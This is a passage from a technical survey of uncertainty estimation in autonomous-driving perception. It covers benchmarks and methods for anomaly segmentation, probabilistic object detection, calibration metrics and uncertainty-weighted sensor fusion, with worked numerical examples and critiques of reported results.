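There is little reason to use sampling to find segmentation errors in a car's perception system, given how well the plain network did in panoptic segmentation. Temperature scaling should come first for calibration in ordinary conditions. When images are corrupted, the case for an ensemble of separately trained networks is stronger, at least judging by the image classifiers that Ovadia and colleagues tested.

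The best reason to use multiple samples is to handle unknown objects, where both U-SEG and Hofman and colleagues found clear gains. A horizontal flip is the easiest method to try first because it needs only one extra pass and no new training or weights. A car could also run the extra passes only when the first prediction is uncertain, but it would then miss any object that the first pass labels confidently and wrongly.

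Deep ensembles make more sense when predictions aren't needed in real time. A developer can run five networks overnight on recorded drives and send annotators the images on which the networks' predictions differ most.

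## Detecting objects the model was never taught

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel a score for belonging to no known class. The known classes are usually the nineteen in the Cityscapes dataset. The score should be high on a lost tyre or a cow in the road, and low on asphalt, cars and pedestrians. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in an unusual colour doesn't count.

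In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) put a tiger into a street scene, and a leading segmentation network without such a score labelled it "person" with high confidence. Softmax has no "none of these" option, so it gives "person" a high probability if the tiger resembles a person much more than it resembles a road, a wall or a car.

### How the benchmarks are built

Fishyscapes has three parts. Static consists of Cityscapes images with objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes pasted in, and some of the images also have synthetic fog. Web is made the same way, with new objects from the internet every three months. Lost & Found consists of real photographs of small hazards on streets and car parks. Blum and colleagues labelled the surroundings in these photographs and removed scenes where the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes already covers those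 classes.

The organisers keep the test images secret and run the submitted programs themselves. If the unknown objects were public, a team could train a classifier to separate those objects from Cityscapes, and a high score would not show that it could detect any others.

Pasting objects into scenes can also distort results, because a method may react to traces of the pasting. For the June 2019 edition of Web, Blum and colleagues blended the new objects in more carefully, for example with motion blur. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of their own density method fell from 78.9% in March to 41.9%, while that of softmax confidence stayed near 18%. They link the drop to the new blending, so their method had probably been reacting in part to such traces.

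SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs and also hides its test labels. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web with 26 kinds of unknown object, which may appear anywhere in the image and cover 14% of all pixels. Its obstacle track has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 kinds of object, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps. This track scores only the road area, and the obstacles cover about 0.1% of the pixels. Anything on the road counts as an obstacle, even if its class is known, because the border between classes such as car and van can be fuzzy.

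Pixel scores such as AUPRC favour large objects. If a scene contains a sofa of 20,000 pixels and a brick of 100, a detector that finds only the sofa catches 99.5% of the unknown pixels but half of the objects. Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions. An object counts as found if the predicted regions that touch it overlap it by more than a set threshold. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on labelled objects. The object score is then

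$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{found}}{2\,\text{found} + \text{missed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. One object found, one missed and one false alarm give 0.5.

### Scores from the logits

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, which may be lower on an unknown object. Suppose a network gives these logits for person, rider and car:

| Pixel | Logits | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Energy |
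|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 12, 8, 7 | 0.976 | 12 | −12.02 |
| Tiger | 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5 | −5.02 |

The energy is $-\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and a high value means that no class has a large logit. With nineteen classes, it is always within $\ln 19$, or about 2.9, of minus the largest logit, so the two scores often rank pixels similarly. Both separate the tiger from the pedestrian in this example, while softmax confidence can't. But ordinary training doesn't force the logits to be small on unknown objects.

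In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) compared such scores on one network with a DINOv2 backbone. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, another cleaned version of the photographs used in Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the largest logit had an AUPRC of 60.2%, compared with 36.9% for softmax entropy. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the two tied at 42.7%, though the largest logit had the better object score.

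Sampling methods do surprisingly badly on the obstacle track, given how much they helped with unknown objects in U-SEG. Chan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 15.7% for softmax confidence, 3.7% for MC dropout and 1.1% for an ensemble. Random scores would get about 0.3%. MC dropout clearly beat softmax on both the pasted and the real images of Fishyscapes. The results probably differ because the obstacle track contains unfamiliar road surfaces and weather, and the sampled predictions may vary as much on these as on an obstacle. Changes in scenery couldn't interfere in U-SEG because its images were paired.

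### Training on borrowed outliers

Many detectors learn from stand-ins for the unknown. An engineer takes objects outside the known classes from a general photo collection such as COCO and pastes them into street images. Training on the known pixels continues as usual. On the pasted pixels, the loss rewards an undecided answer, for example with

$$L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k$$

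This loss is smallest when all $K$ classes have the same probability. With nineteen classes, the loss for a pasted pixel is 7.1 if the model assigns 99% to one class and splits the rest evenly, and 2.9 if it assigns all classes the same probability. After training, ordinary softmax entropy can serve as the anomaly score.

In Shoeb and colleagues' experiments with a DINOv2 network, outlier training raised the AUPRC of softmax entropy from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound-NoKnown and from 42.7% to 81.5% on the obstacle track. It also reduced mIoU on the known classes by 1.6 points with this method and by 2.5 points with RbA, another outlier-trained method. That is a poor trade if unknown objects are rare and known ones, such as pedestrians, are common.

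### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood-ratio detector avoids this cost by leaving the segmentation network unchanged and training a small separate network on its features. It compares how common a feature $x$ is among borrowed outliers and among known pixels:

$$\text{LR}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Density among known pixels alone can't distinguish a rare class from an unknown one. Suppose the features of a bicycle (rare) and a fridge (unknown) both have a density of 0.001 among known pixels. If their densities among the outliers are 0.0001 and 0.01, the ratio of outlier density to known density is 0.1 for the bicycle and 10 for the fridge. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (2024), which introduced the UEM detector, notes that plain density models sometimes give unknown inputs a high likelihood.

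The detector can get the ratio from a classifier without estimating either density. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of known and borrowed features and gives a feature a probability $P$ of being borrowed, the ratio is $P/(1-P)$. A probability of 0.9 means a ratio of 9.

Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the ordinary classifier with an evidential one. It outputs evidence $e_{\text{out}}$ and $e_{\text{in}}$, and the score is

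$$\frac{e_{\text{out}} + 1}{e_{\text{in}} + 1}$$

Evidence of 100 and 10 gives a score of 9.2, while evidence of 0.1 and 0.01, which is in the same proportion, gives only 1.09. Adding one to each value pulls the score towards 1 when there is little evidence. Because the method uses only this ratio, the criticism that evidential networks don't measure ignorance largely doesn't apply to it.

Hölle and colleagues trained both versions on the same DINOv2 features, with COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes images:

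| Test set | AUPRC, ordinary | AUPRC, evidential | FPR@95, ordinary | FPR@95, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track | 92.6 | 94.2 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Obstacle track | 86.6 | 91.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 73.7 | 80.9 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | 91.3 | 93.0 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9 | 95.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The evidential version performed best on every dataset, with the clearest lead on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose boxes and pallets are unlike the COCO objects. The paper's claim to the lowest average FPR@95 of any method, at 2.5%, is weaker because each competitor's average covers only those of the five datasets for which it has reported results. On the four datasets with reported results for UNO, a rival method, UNO averages 2.4% and the new method 2.8%, although UNO had more training data.

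Their explanation for the gain is also less convincing than the gain itself. They illustrate "overconfident extrapolation" with two overlapping bell curves centred at −0.4 and 0.4, where an ordinary classifier becomes very confident far from the centre. But the true ratio between these curves at $x = 6$ is $e^{4.8}$, or about 120, so 99% confidence is correct there. The cautious classifier is wrong in this example, though caution may still help with real features, where nobody knows the true curves.

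### Pixels that no mask claims

With Mask2Former, a pixel's support for class $k$ is the sum over the candidate masks of how strongly mask $i$ covers the pixel, $m_i$, times the probability $p_i(k)$ that the mask shows that class. RbA ("rejected by all") turns this into an anomaly score:

$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tanh\Bigl(\sum_i p_i(k)\, m_i\Bigr)$$

If a car mask covers a pixel at 0.95 and has a 98% probability of showing a car, the pixel's support for "car" is 0.93 and its score is about −0.73. If the only mask near a sofa covers a sofa pixel at 0.1 and has a 50% probability of showing a car, the pixel's score is about −0.05, much closer to the maximum of zero. Unlike softmax probabilities, the supports don't have to add up to one, so a pixel can belong to no class.

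Without training on outliers, RbA reaches an AUPRC of 87.9% and an FPR@95 of 3.3% on the obstacle track. Outlier training improves these to 95.1% and 0.08%. Mask2Anomaly uses borrowed objects to learn to distinguish the masks of known things from those of unknown things, and UNO adds an output that learns to find outliers directly. These methods depend on the Mask2Former design. RbA and UNO use a 200-million-parameter backbone, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time driving. Such methods can also get a whole region wrong at once because they judge masks instead of pixels.

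### Comparing features with the training data

Detectors based on distance or density in feature space need no outliers for training. In 2023, Galesso, Argus and Brox applied nearest-neighbour search in their method, cDNP. It reached an AUPRC of 85.6% on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs that was later extended into the anomaly track.

PixOOD avoids storing and searching every training feature. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe how it works. A frozen DINOv2 backbone turns each patch of 14 by 14 pixels into a feature vector. For every class, the program computes two numbers: a logit from a small trained network, and the distance to the nearest of 1,000 prototypes that summarise the class. It then compares how likely this pair of numbers is for the class and for a reference distribution of unknown patches. Finally, it looks up what share of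 the class's own training patches had a ratio no higher than this one. Call this share $F_c$. The anomaly score is

$$s = 1 - \max_c F_c$$

A patch that looks more typical of road than 40% of training road patches, and fits every other class worse, scores 0.6. A patch that ranks in the lowest 1% for every class scores above 0.99. An engineer can therefore set a threshold of 0.99 without labelled examples of unknown objects and expect at most about 1% of patches from known classes to exceed it, provided those classes still look as they did in training.

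De Martino and colleagues also showed that the method can run fast enough for a car. With a smaller backbone, they raised its speed from about 4 to 75 images a second on an embedded NVIDIA computer, using images 640 pixels wide. Most of the gain came from moving the final scoring from the processor to the graphics chip and compiling the whole program for that hardware.

Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, tried to avoid any training beyond that of the segmentation network. They group the features of each image into five clusters and flag a cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have a largest logit below 1.5. On RoadAnomaly this gave an AUPRC of 50.0% and an FPR@95 of 61.6%, far behind cDNP. They report a lower AUPRC of 45.1% for the outlier-trained PEBAL, but Hölle and colleagues list PEBAL at 62.4% on the same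 set. The design also seems badly suited to small hazards. A tyre is unlikely to get one of only five clusters to itself, and if it were grouped with the road, it would be too small to make up 30% of that cluster.

Training-free detection can do better than these weak results. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8% on the anomaly track without training, about the same as the mask-based Maskomaly from 2023.

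### Networks that predict the segmenter's mistakes

An observer network learns from the segmentation network's errors instead of from outliers. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues introduced one such network, ObsNet, in *Triggering Failures* (2021). It takes the image and the segmentation network's internal features and predicts, for each pixel, whether the segmentation is wrong. The segmentation network stays frozen, so its accuracy doesn't change.

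A well-trained network makes few mistakes on its own training images, so the observer has few to learn from. Besnier and colleagues induce more by adding small, deliberately misleading changes to random regions of the image. Whether this teaches the observer about unknown objects depends on how closely the induced errors resemble those that unknown objects cause, such as mistaking a sofa for a car. FlowEneDet similarly learns from the features of correctly and wrongly classified pixels. Its AUPRC is 73.7% on the obstacle track and 79.8% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, well ahead of softmax confidence but behind the leading methods.

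### Leading results

The percentages below come from Chan, Hölle, Shoeb and their colleagues. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2025) describes the segment-based ratio, which scores whole segments from the Segment Anything Model instead of single pixels.

| Method | Borrowed outliers | Anomaly track, AUPRC | Obstacle track, AUPRC | Obstacle track, object $F_1$ |
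|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | Yes | 96.3 | 93.2 | 77.7 |
| UEM | Yes | 95.6 | 94.4 | 43.3 |
| RbA | Yes | 94.5 | 95.1 | 57.4 |
| Segment-based ratio | Yes | – | 92.0 | 78.4 |
| PixOOD | No | 68.9 | 88.9 | 50.8 |
| Softmax confidence | No | 28.0 | 15.7 | 6.3 |

UEM beats the segment-based ratio at the pixel level, but its object-level score is only slightly more than half as high. A few scattered false pixels barely affect AUPRC, but each cluster of them can count as a false object. The segment-based method can't score an object if the Segment Anything Model proposes no segment for it, which probably explains its FPR@95 of 100% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. If more than 5% of the unknown pixels have the lowest possible score, detecting 95% of them requires flagging every pixel.

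Progress among the best methods has become hard to measure. Shoeb and colleagues called the existing benchmarks saturated in their 2025 survey, although *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) still improved on Mask2Anomaly by 6.4 points on the anomaly track.

### Does outlier training only teach the outliers?

COCO contains cows, horses and sheep, and the anomaly track also contains animals, so a detector trained on COCO objects may find a cow in the road without having learned to detect unknown objects. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether such objects are still out-of-distribution. They also exclude Fishyscapes Static from their comparison because its objects are pasted into the images, which resembles the training procedure.

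The best reply to this objection is that outlier training more than doubled the AUPRC of softmax entropy on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where the photographs are real and the boxes and pallets differ from the COCO objects. The detector must have learned something more general, perhaps what an object on a road looks like. Another reply is that PixOOD reached 85.1% on the same set without any outliers, about the same as softmax entropy with outlier training.

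But LostAndFound-NoKnown has only seven kinds of object, and PixOOD fell far behind on the more varied anomaly track. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how the choice of outliers affects detection. Training one detector on several outlier collections and testing each version on the same real objects would show how much of the gain depends on that choice.

### Small and distant objects

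Chan and colleagues found that all the methods they tested had trouble with smaller objects. The best method on the obstacle track missed 136 of 388 objects even at the loosest overlap threshold, and raised 151 false alarms.

Geometry explains some of this. With a focal length of 2,200 pixels, a tyre 0.6 metres across spans 13 pixels at a distance of 100 metres, which is less than one DINOv2 patch. If the program shrinks the image from 2,048 to 640 pixels wide to save time, the tyre spans only 4 pixels. When De Martino and colleagues reduced the width of railway images from 1,792 to 640 pixels, AUPRC fell from 56.8% to 10.6% with DINOv3, which uses 16-pixel patches, but only from 43.6% to 39.5% with DINOv2. The accuracy lost by running at 75 images a second therefore depends on the backbone.

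Object scores at least reveal the misses, and newer methods score much higher, with UNO reaching 77.7% compared with 54.2% for the best method in the 2021 paper. A car also has more than one chance to detect an object as it approaches, since the same tyre spans 22 pixels at 60 metres. However, the standard obstacle evaluation discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. Shoeb and colleagues object that this hides how well some methods find tiny objects and does not penalise methods that scatter small false alarms over the road.

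### Familiar things that look strange

Many anomaly scores also rise for known classes in unfamiliar conditions. Blum and colleagues saw many false alarms on the real Fishyscapes photographs, whose housing areas and car parks look different from the scenes in Cityscapes. Their density method did far worse on the obstacle track, which has varied road surfaces. Chan and colleagues counted 10,972 false regions in 327 images, about 34 per image.

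Likelihood ratios are one answer, because an odd-looking bicycle should still resemble the borrowed outliers less than a fridge does. Another is to adapt the model to the new conditions before looking for objects, as ATTA does. However, ATTA nearly doubles the running time and reached only 76.3% on the obstacle track.

The usual solution is to look only at the road. There, mistaking a strange car for an unknown object does little harm, since the vehicle must avoid it either way. De Martino and colleagues measured how much this restriction improves the scores. On Lost and Found, PixOOD's AUPRC was 87.5% within the road region but 0.2% over the full frame, where detecting 95% of the obstacle pixels meant also flagging 70% of all other pixels. They treat the dataset as fully labelled, but Blum and Chan both report that the original labels cover only the obstacles and the road. Some of the flagged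 pixels may therefore belong to real unknown objects, but surely not enough to account for the 70%.

A car has to find the road region itself, usually with another network, and that network may leave a gap in the region where the obstacle is. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether it would then be more efficient to find the road first and separate it from whatever stands on it, without a detector for unknown classes.

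## Uncertainty in object detection and sensor fusion

An object detector outputs only a list of boxes, so if it misses a pedestrian altogether, it has no box to attach an uncertainty estimate to. It can attach one to a box that has the wrong class, is in the wrong place or marks an object that isn't there. A segmentation network scores every pixel, so even a person it mistakes for road has a score that might reveal the mistake.

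### A variance for the position of a box

Ordinary detectors output a score for an object's class but no measure of uncertainty for its position. *Gaussian YOLOv3* (Choi, Chun and colleagues, 2019) adds one to YOLOv3, a fast detector that divides the image into a grid and predicts three boxes per cell. Each box has two centre coordinates, a width, a height, class scores and an objectness score, which rates whether the box contains any object. The modified network outputs a mean and a variance for each of the four position numbers and learns them with the Gaussian loss. This adds 0.04% to the computation.

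A planner usually needs the edges, for example to know how far a parked car sticks out into the lane. The left edge is the centre minus half the width, so if the two errors are independent,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{left}} = \sigma^2_{\text{centre}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^2_{\text{width}}$$

If the errors are independent, standard deviations of 6 pixels for a box's centre and 20 for its width give 11.7 pixels for its left or right edge. But the errors are often correlated. If the detector misses the hidden rear of a car, the box is both too narrow and off-centre, and the network does not output the correlation between these errors.

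Choi and colleagues also use the variances to filter boxes:

$$\text{score} = \text{objectness} \times \text{class score} \times (1 - \bar u)$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average of the four variances, which the network keeps between 0 and 1. With objectness and class scores of 0.9, a box scores 0.73 if $\bar u$ is 0.1. If $\bar u$ is 0.5, the box scores 0.41, and a score threshold of 0.5 removes it.

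On KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, false detections fell from 1,681 to 985, and correct ones rose from 13,575 to 14,560 out of 17,607 objects. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy score for detectors, rose from 80.5 to 83.6. The new factor can only lower a score, so the extra correct detections must come from the training. Choi and colleagues credit the Gaussian loss, which reduces the influence of inconsistent labels. Raising YOLOv3's threshold might also have removed some of the false detections. On BDD, a larger driving dataset with a stricter overlap requirement, the new detector still failed to match about two-thirds of the objects.

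### What the deleted duplicates contained

Detectors typically propose several overlapping boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes those that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-best remaining box. If eight boxes for a van have the same left edge but their right edges differ by 30 pixels because a tree hides that side, the box that is kept doesn't record this variation. Suppression can also delete every box for a real pedestrian who overlaps enough with another.

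Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, recovered some of this information without retraining the network. For each surviving box, they collected the deleted boxes that overlapped it by more than 0.75 and computed the confidence-weighted mean and covariance of the corners. The covariance is only a rough guide to the likely error, because the 0.75 threshold excludes the boxes that differ most from the surviving one, and one network can misplace all its boxes in the same way.

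### Probability-based detection quality

Ordinary mAP takes no account of stated position uncertainty, so Hall and colleagues introduced probability-based detection quality (PDQ). Gaussians for two opposite corners of a box give every pixel $x$ a probability $P(x)$ of lying inside it. For an object with pixels $S$, and with $V$ for the pixels that the detection covers outside the object's true box, the spatial quality is

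$$Q_S = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\ln P(x) + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in V}\ln\bigl(1-P(x)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The label quality $Q_L$ is the probability given to the true class. Each object matches at most one detection, and the final score is

$$\text{PDQ} = \frac{\sum \sqrt{Q_S\,Q_L}}{\text{matched} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed}}$$

where the sum covers the matched pairs. A missed object therefore lowers the score, even though it has no box.

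Suppose a detector's box covers 90% of an object and nothing outside it. An ordinary detector outputs no position uncertainty, so Hall and colleagues assign a probability of $10^{-14}$ to every pixel outside its box. The uncovered 10% of the object then reduces $Q_S$ to 0.04. If the detector instead gave a probability of 0.5 to the uncovered pixels and to an equal number just outside the true box, $Q_S$ would be 0.87. With a class probability of 0.9, the pair score is 0.19 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

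They tested several detectors on COCO, including Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them:

| Version of Faster R-CNN | Minimum confidence | mAP | PDQ | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 37.4 | 11.9 | 20,444 | 12,258 |
| Deleted boxes reused | 0.5 | 35.5 | 28.4 | 10,016 | 13,347 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 39.0 | 4.4 | 130,009 | 6,859 |

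Reusing the deleted boxes more than doubled PDQ, although the size of the gain depends partly on the choice of $10^{-14}$. Lowering the minimum confidence avoided 44% of the misses, but the extra false alarms cut PDQ by almost two-thirds. PDQ weights misses and false alarms equally, which a vehicle designer may well not want.

*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that users of PDQ still have to choose the minimum confidence first, although Hall and colleagues present the measure as free of arbitrary thresholds. The Robotic Vision Challenge, described in *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (2019), used PDQ to score entries. One entry, *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019), proposed simple post-processing to raise its PDQ and stated that these steps were not meant to solve the underlying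 problem.

PDQ is also not a proper scoring rule, as Harakeh and Waslander (2021) note in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*. Suppose the box is perfect and 70% of objects that look like this one are cars and 30% are vans. If the detector gives "car" a probability of $p$, its expected pair score is $0.7\sqrt{p} + 0.3\sqrt{1-p}$. This is highest at $p = 0.84$ rather than at the true frequency of 0.7, so the score rewards overconfidence.

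### Misleading variances

Harakeh and Waslander added variance outputs to three detectors and trained each one with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood and with an alternative called the energy score:

| Detector | mAP, likelihood | mAP, energy score | Box calibration error, likelihood | Box calibration error, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 37.1 | 40.0 | 0.051 | 0.007 |
| RetinaNet | 35.1 | 36.0 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
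| Faster R-CNN | 37.1 | 37.3 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

When trained with a negative log-likelihood loss, DETR and RetinaNet predicted large variances even for accurate boxes. This loss penalizes a variance that is too small much more than one that is too large. For an error of 1 pixel, the best variance is 1, which gives a loss of 0.5. A variance 100 times too small gives a loss of 47.7, while one 100 times too large gives only 2.3. DETR and RetinaNet also train on many boxes that overlap their objects poorly, for which a large variance is correct. Because the penalty for excess variance is weak, the detectors probably learn to predict large variances for accurate boxes too. Faster R-CNN trains on few poorly overlapping boxes and did not have this problem.

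The energy score draws $M$ sample boxes $z_i$ from the predicted distribution and compares them with the true box $z$:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\lVert z_i - z\rVert - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert$$

The first term is the average distance from the truth. The second lowers the score as the spread grows, so zero variance isn't automatically best. For a single coordinate whose predicted mean is exactly right, the score is about $0.23\sigma$. Making $\sigma$ ten times larger makes the energy score ten times worse but raises the likelihood loss by only 2.3.

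For boxes with an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5, the large variances DETR learns from likelihood training fit the errors slightly better than those it learns from the energy score. Harakeh and Waslander still prefer the energy score because correct boxes outnumber these boxes by at least two to one. Their preference is reasonable on average, but a car may depend on the variance most when the box is badly placed.

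For boxes with an overlap below 0.5, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN with either loss predict less uncertainty as the boxes get worse, so a planner would trust the worst of these boxes more than the better ones. Both detectors learn positions mainly from boxes with an overlap of 0.5 to 0.9. DETR trains on the whole range and doesn't have this problem.

### Calibration, and how deleting boxes improves it

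A detector's confidence reflects both whether an object exists and what it is. Detection ECE (D-ECE), from *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), compares mean confidence with precision, the share of reported boxes that have the right class and overlap enough with an object. D-ECE can also group boxes by position and size, which could reveal that a detector calibrated overall is overconfident about small, distant objects.

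In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) object to calibration metrics that don't consider both class and position. D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the overlap threshold the same as a perfect one. A localisation-aware version can compare confidence with precision multiplied by average overlap. If boxes are right 90% of the time with an average overlap of 0.8, their confidence should be 0.72.

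Neither version counts missed objects, so deleting boxes can improve both. Suppose a set of scenes contains 100 pedestrians. A detector outputs 60 boxes at 0.9 confidence, 54 of them correct, and 100 boxes at 0.4 confidence, 20 of them correct.

| Boxes kept | Calibration error | Pedestrians found | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 160 | 0.125 | 74 | 26 |
| Confidence above 0.5 | 0 | 54 | 46 |

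Removing the badly calibrated boxes eliminates the calibration error, but it also removes the detections of 20 pedestrians, so the car now misses nearly half of the people.

A paper could make its detector look better by measuring calibration on a shorter list of boxes and mAP on a longer one, since extra low-confidence boxes usually raise mAP. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) criticised the usual evaluation mainly for such mismatched sets, sensitivity to the threshold and neglect of missed objects, according to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026). When Kuzucu and colleagues evaluated calibration and accuracy on the same boxes, isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR, a detector trained specifically for good calibration, by more than 7 points of D-ECE on COCO.

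Isotonic regression uses held-out images to fit a rising step function from raw confidence to observed precision. It takes much less computation than retraining a detector, so a new calibration loss should have to outperform it. *Correctness Metric Matters* argues that such losses are still worthwhile if they correct something that rescaling confidence can't, such as a poor definition of a correct box. A 2-pixel sideways error reduces overlap (intersection over union) to 0.94 for a box 60 pixels square, but to 0.5 for one 6 pixels square. The paper concerns people seen from drones and treats overlap as stable for vehicles, but a distant pedestrian can also be only a few pixels wide.

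Recalibration can't recover objects that a detector misses in bad weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares studies by Oksuz and colleagues and by Kuzucu and colleagues. Oksuz and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN variant on street scenes from a different dataset and found that most of its errors were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression improved localisation-aware calibration on artificially fogged Cityscapes images, but the boxes were still less accurate. Both studies set their thresholds on validation data from the training distribution, so those thresholds don't guarantee a miss rate in fog. Conformal prediction can guarantee how often boxes contain their objects, but only under certain conditions.

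### Ev-YOLO

YOLOv8, a later detector in the YOLO family, already outputs a distribution for each edge of a bounding box. It divides the range of possible distances from a reference point to the edge into 16 bins and gives each bin a probability. *Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) replaces these probabilities with evidence, using evidential learning. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each bin, and an edge with less total evidence gets a higher uncertainty. The network also outputs evidence for and against the presence of each class.

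Ev-YOLO and the standard YOLOv8n were trained on 6,481 KITTI images and tested on 1,000 others. Both were also tested, without further training, on nuScenes and on MUSES, which includes severe weather. The tests covered only cars and pedestrians.

| | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP at 0.5 overlap, YOLOv8n | 90.95 | 6.05 | 17.80 |
| mAP at 0.5 overlap, Ev-YOLO | 86.30 | 6.70 | 17.32 |
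| AUROC for wrong boxes, YOLOv8n | 79.08 | 82.76 | 88.45 |
| AUROC for wrong boxes, Ev-YOLO | 94.43 | 98.17 | 97.93 |
| ECE, YOLOv8n | 0.0335 | 0.1539 | 0.1882 |
| ECE, Ev-YOLO | 0.0051 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |

The AUROC rows use the entropy of the edge distributions for both detectors and show a large gain. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues' evidence-based uncertainty did slightly worse than entropy on all three datasets. Evidential training seems to have helped here even though its own uncertainty measure did not, which fits Shen and colleagues' doubts about what that measure means. Accuracy dropped by 4.65 points on KITTI, which is hardly negligible, although the paper describes accuracy as essentially unchanged.

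AUROC covers only the boxes a detector reports, and each detector reports a different set. On MUSES, both detectors have an mAP below 7, so even an excellent ranking of their boxes would be of little use for driving. The AUROC of ordinary YOLOv8n also rises on the unfamiliar datasets, so wrong boxes may be easier to spot there.

The tiny calibration errors warrant even more caution. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not recalibrate YOLOv8n and that slight underconfidence lowers Ev-YOLO's ECE. The paper also gives no minimum confidence for the boxes. If a test included 10,000 wrong boxes at a confidence of 0.001 and 100 boxes at 0.5, of which 40 were right, the ECE would be only 0.002, even though the confidence of the 100 boxes that matter would be ten percentage points too high.

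### Three dimensions and several sensors

A vehicle needs boxes in three dimensions, where a camera's weak point is distance. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is much better at this. If both sensors detect the same car, the standard way to combine their estimates weights each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat x = \frac{x_c/\sigma_c^2 + x_l/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_l^2}$$

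Suppose the camera places the car at 30 metres with a variance of 9, and the lidar places it at 27 metres with a variance of 1. The combined estimate is 27.3 metres. If low sun blinds the camera but its network still outputs a variance of 0.5, the estimate moves to 29 metres. Accurate fusion therefore depends on well-calibrated variances. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) found that a lidar detector's predicted uncertainties were miscalibrated, and that recalibration reduced this error significantly. A second sensor also offers some protection against misses, because the lidar may detect an object that the camera does not.

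### CRUISE

*CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) weights sensor features by their uncertainty before predicting any boxes. It first converts camera, lidar and radar features to a shared overhead grid. It then compares the features at each grid position with those stored from a quarter of the training samples, and uses the distance to the nearest match as a first estimate of uncertainty. AnomalyGPT, a vision-language model originally built to find industrial defects, refines this estimate into a map $W$. Multiplying the features by $1 - W$ suppresses the unreliable regions.

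The program also gives each sensor $m$ an overall uncertainty score $Q_m$ between 0 and 1. With the paper's settings, the sensor's weight is

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-Q_m} + V/2}{\sum_k \bigl(e^{-Q_k} + V/2\bigr)}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the scores across sensors. With just a camera and a lidar, equal scores give each a weight of 0.5. If glare raises the camera's score to 0.9 while the lidar's is 0.1, the weights become 0.33 and 0.67. The shift is modest, so most of the suppression of a blinded camera has to come from the map. The variance term actually works against the shift, since it adds the same amount to every sensor. Without it, the weights would be 0.31 and 0.69.

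Wang and colleagues tested the system on aiMotive, a driving dataset, with artificial corruptions that they used only in testing. Its closest rivals were InfNoise, which adds noise inside the network and measures how much the output changes, and LDU, a single-pass method. The table gives average precision in percent:

| Method | Motion blur | Over-exposure | Under-exposure | Lidar noise | Mean | Seconds per frame |
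|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUISE | 66.0 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 0.70 |
| InfNoise | 62.6 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 0.62 |
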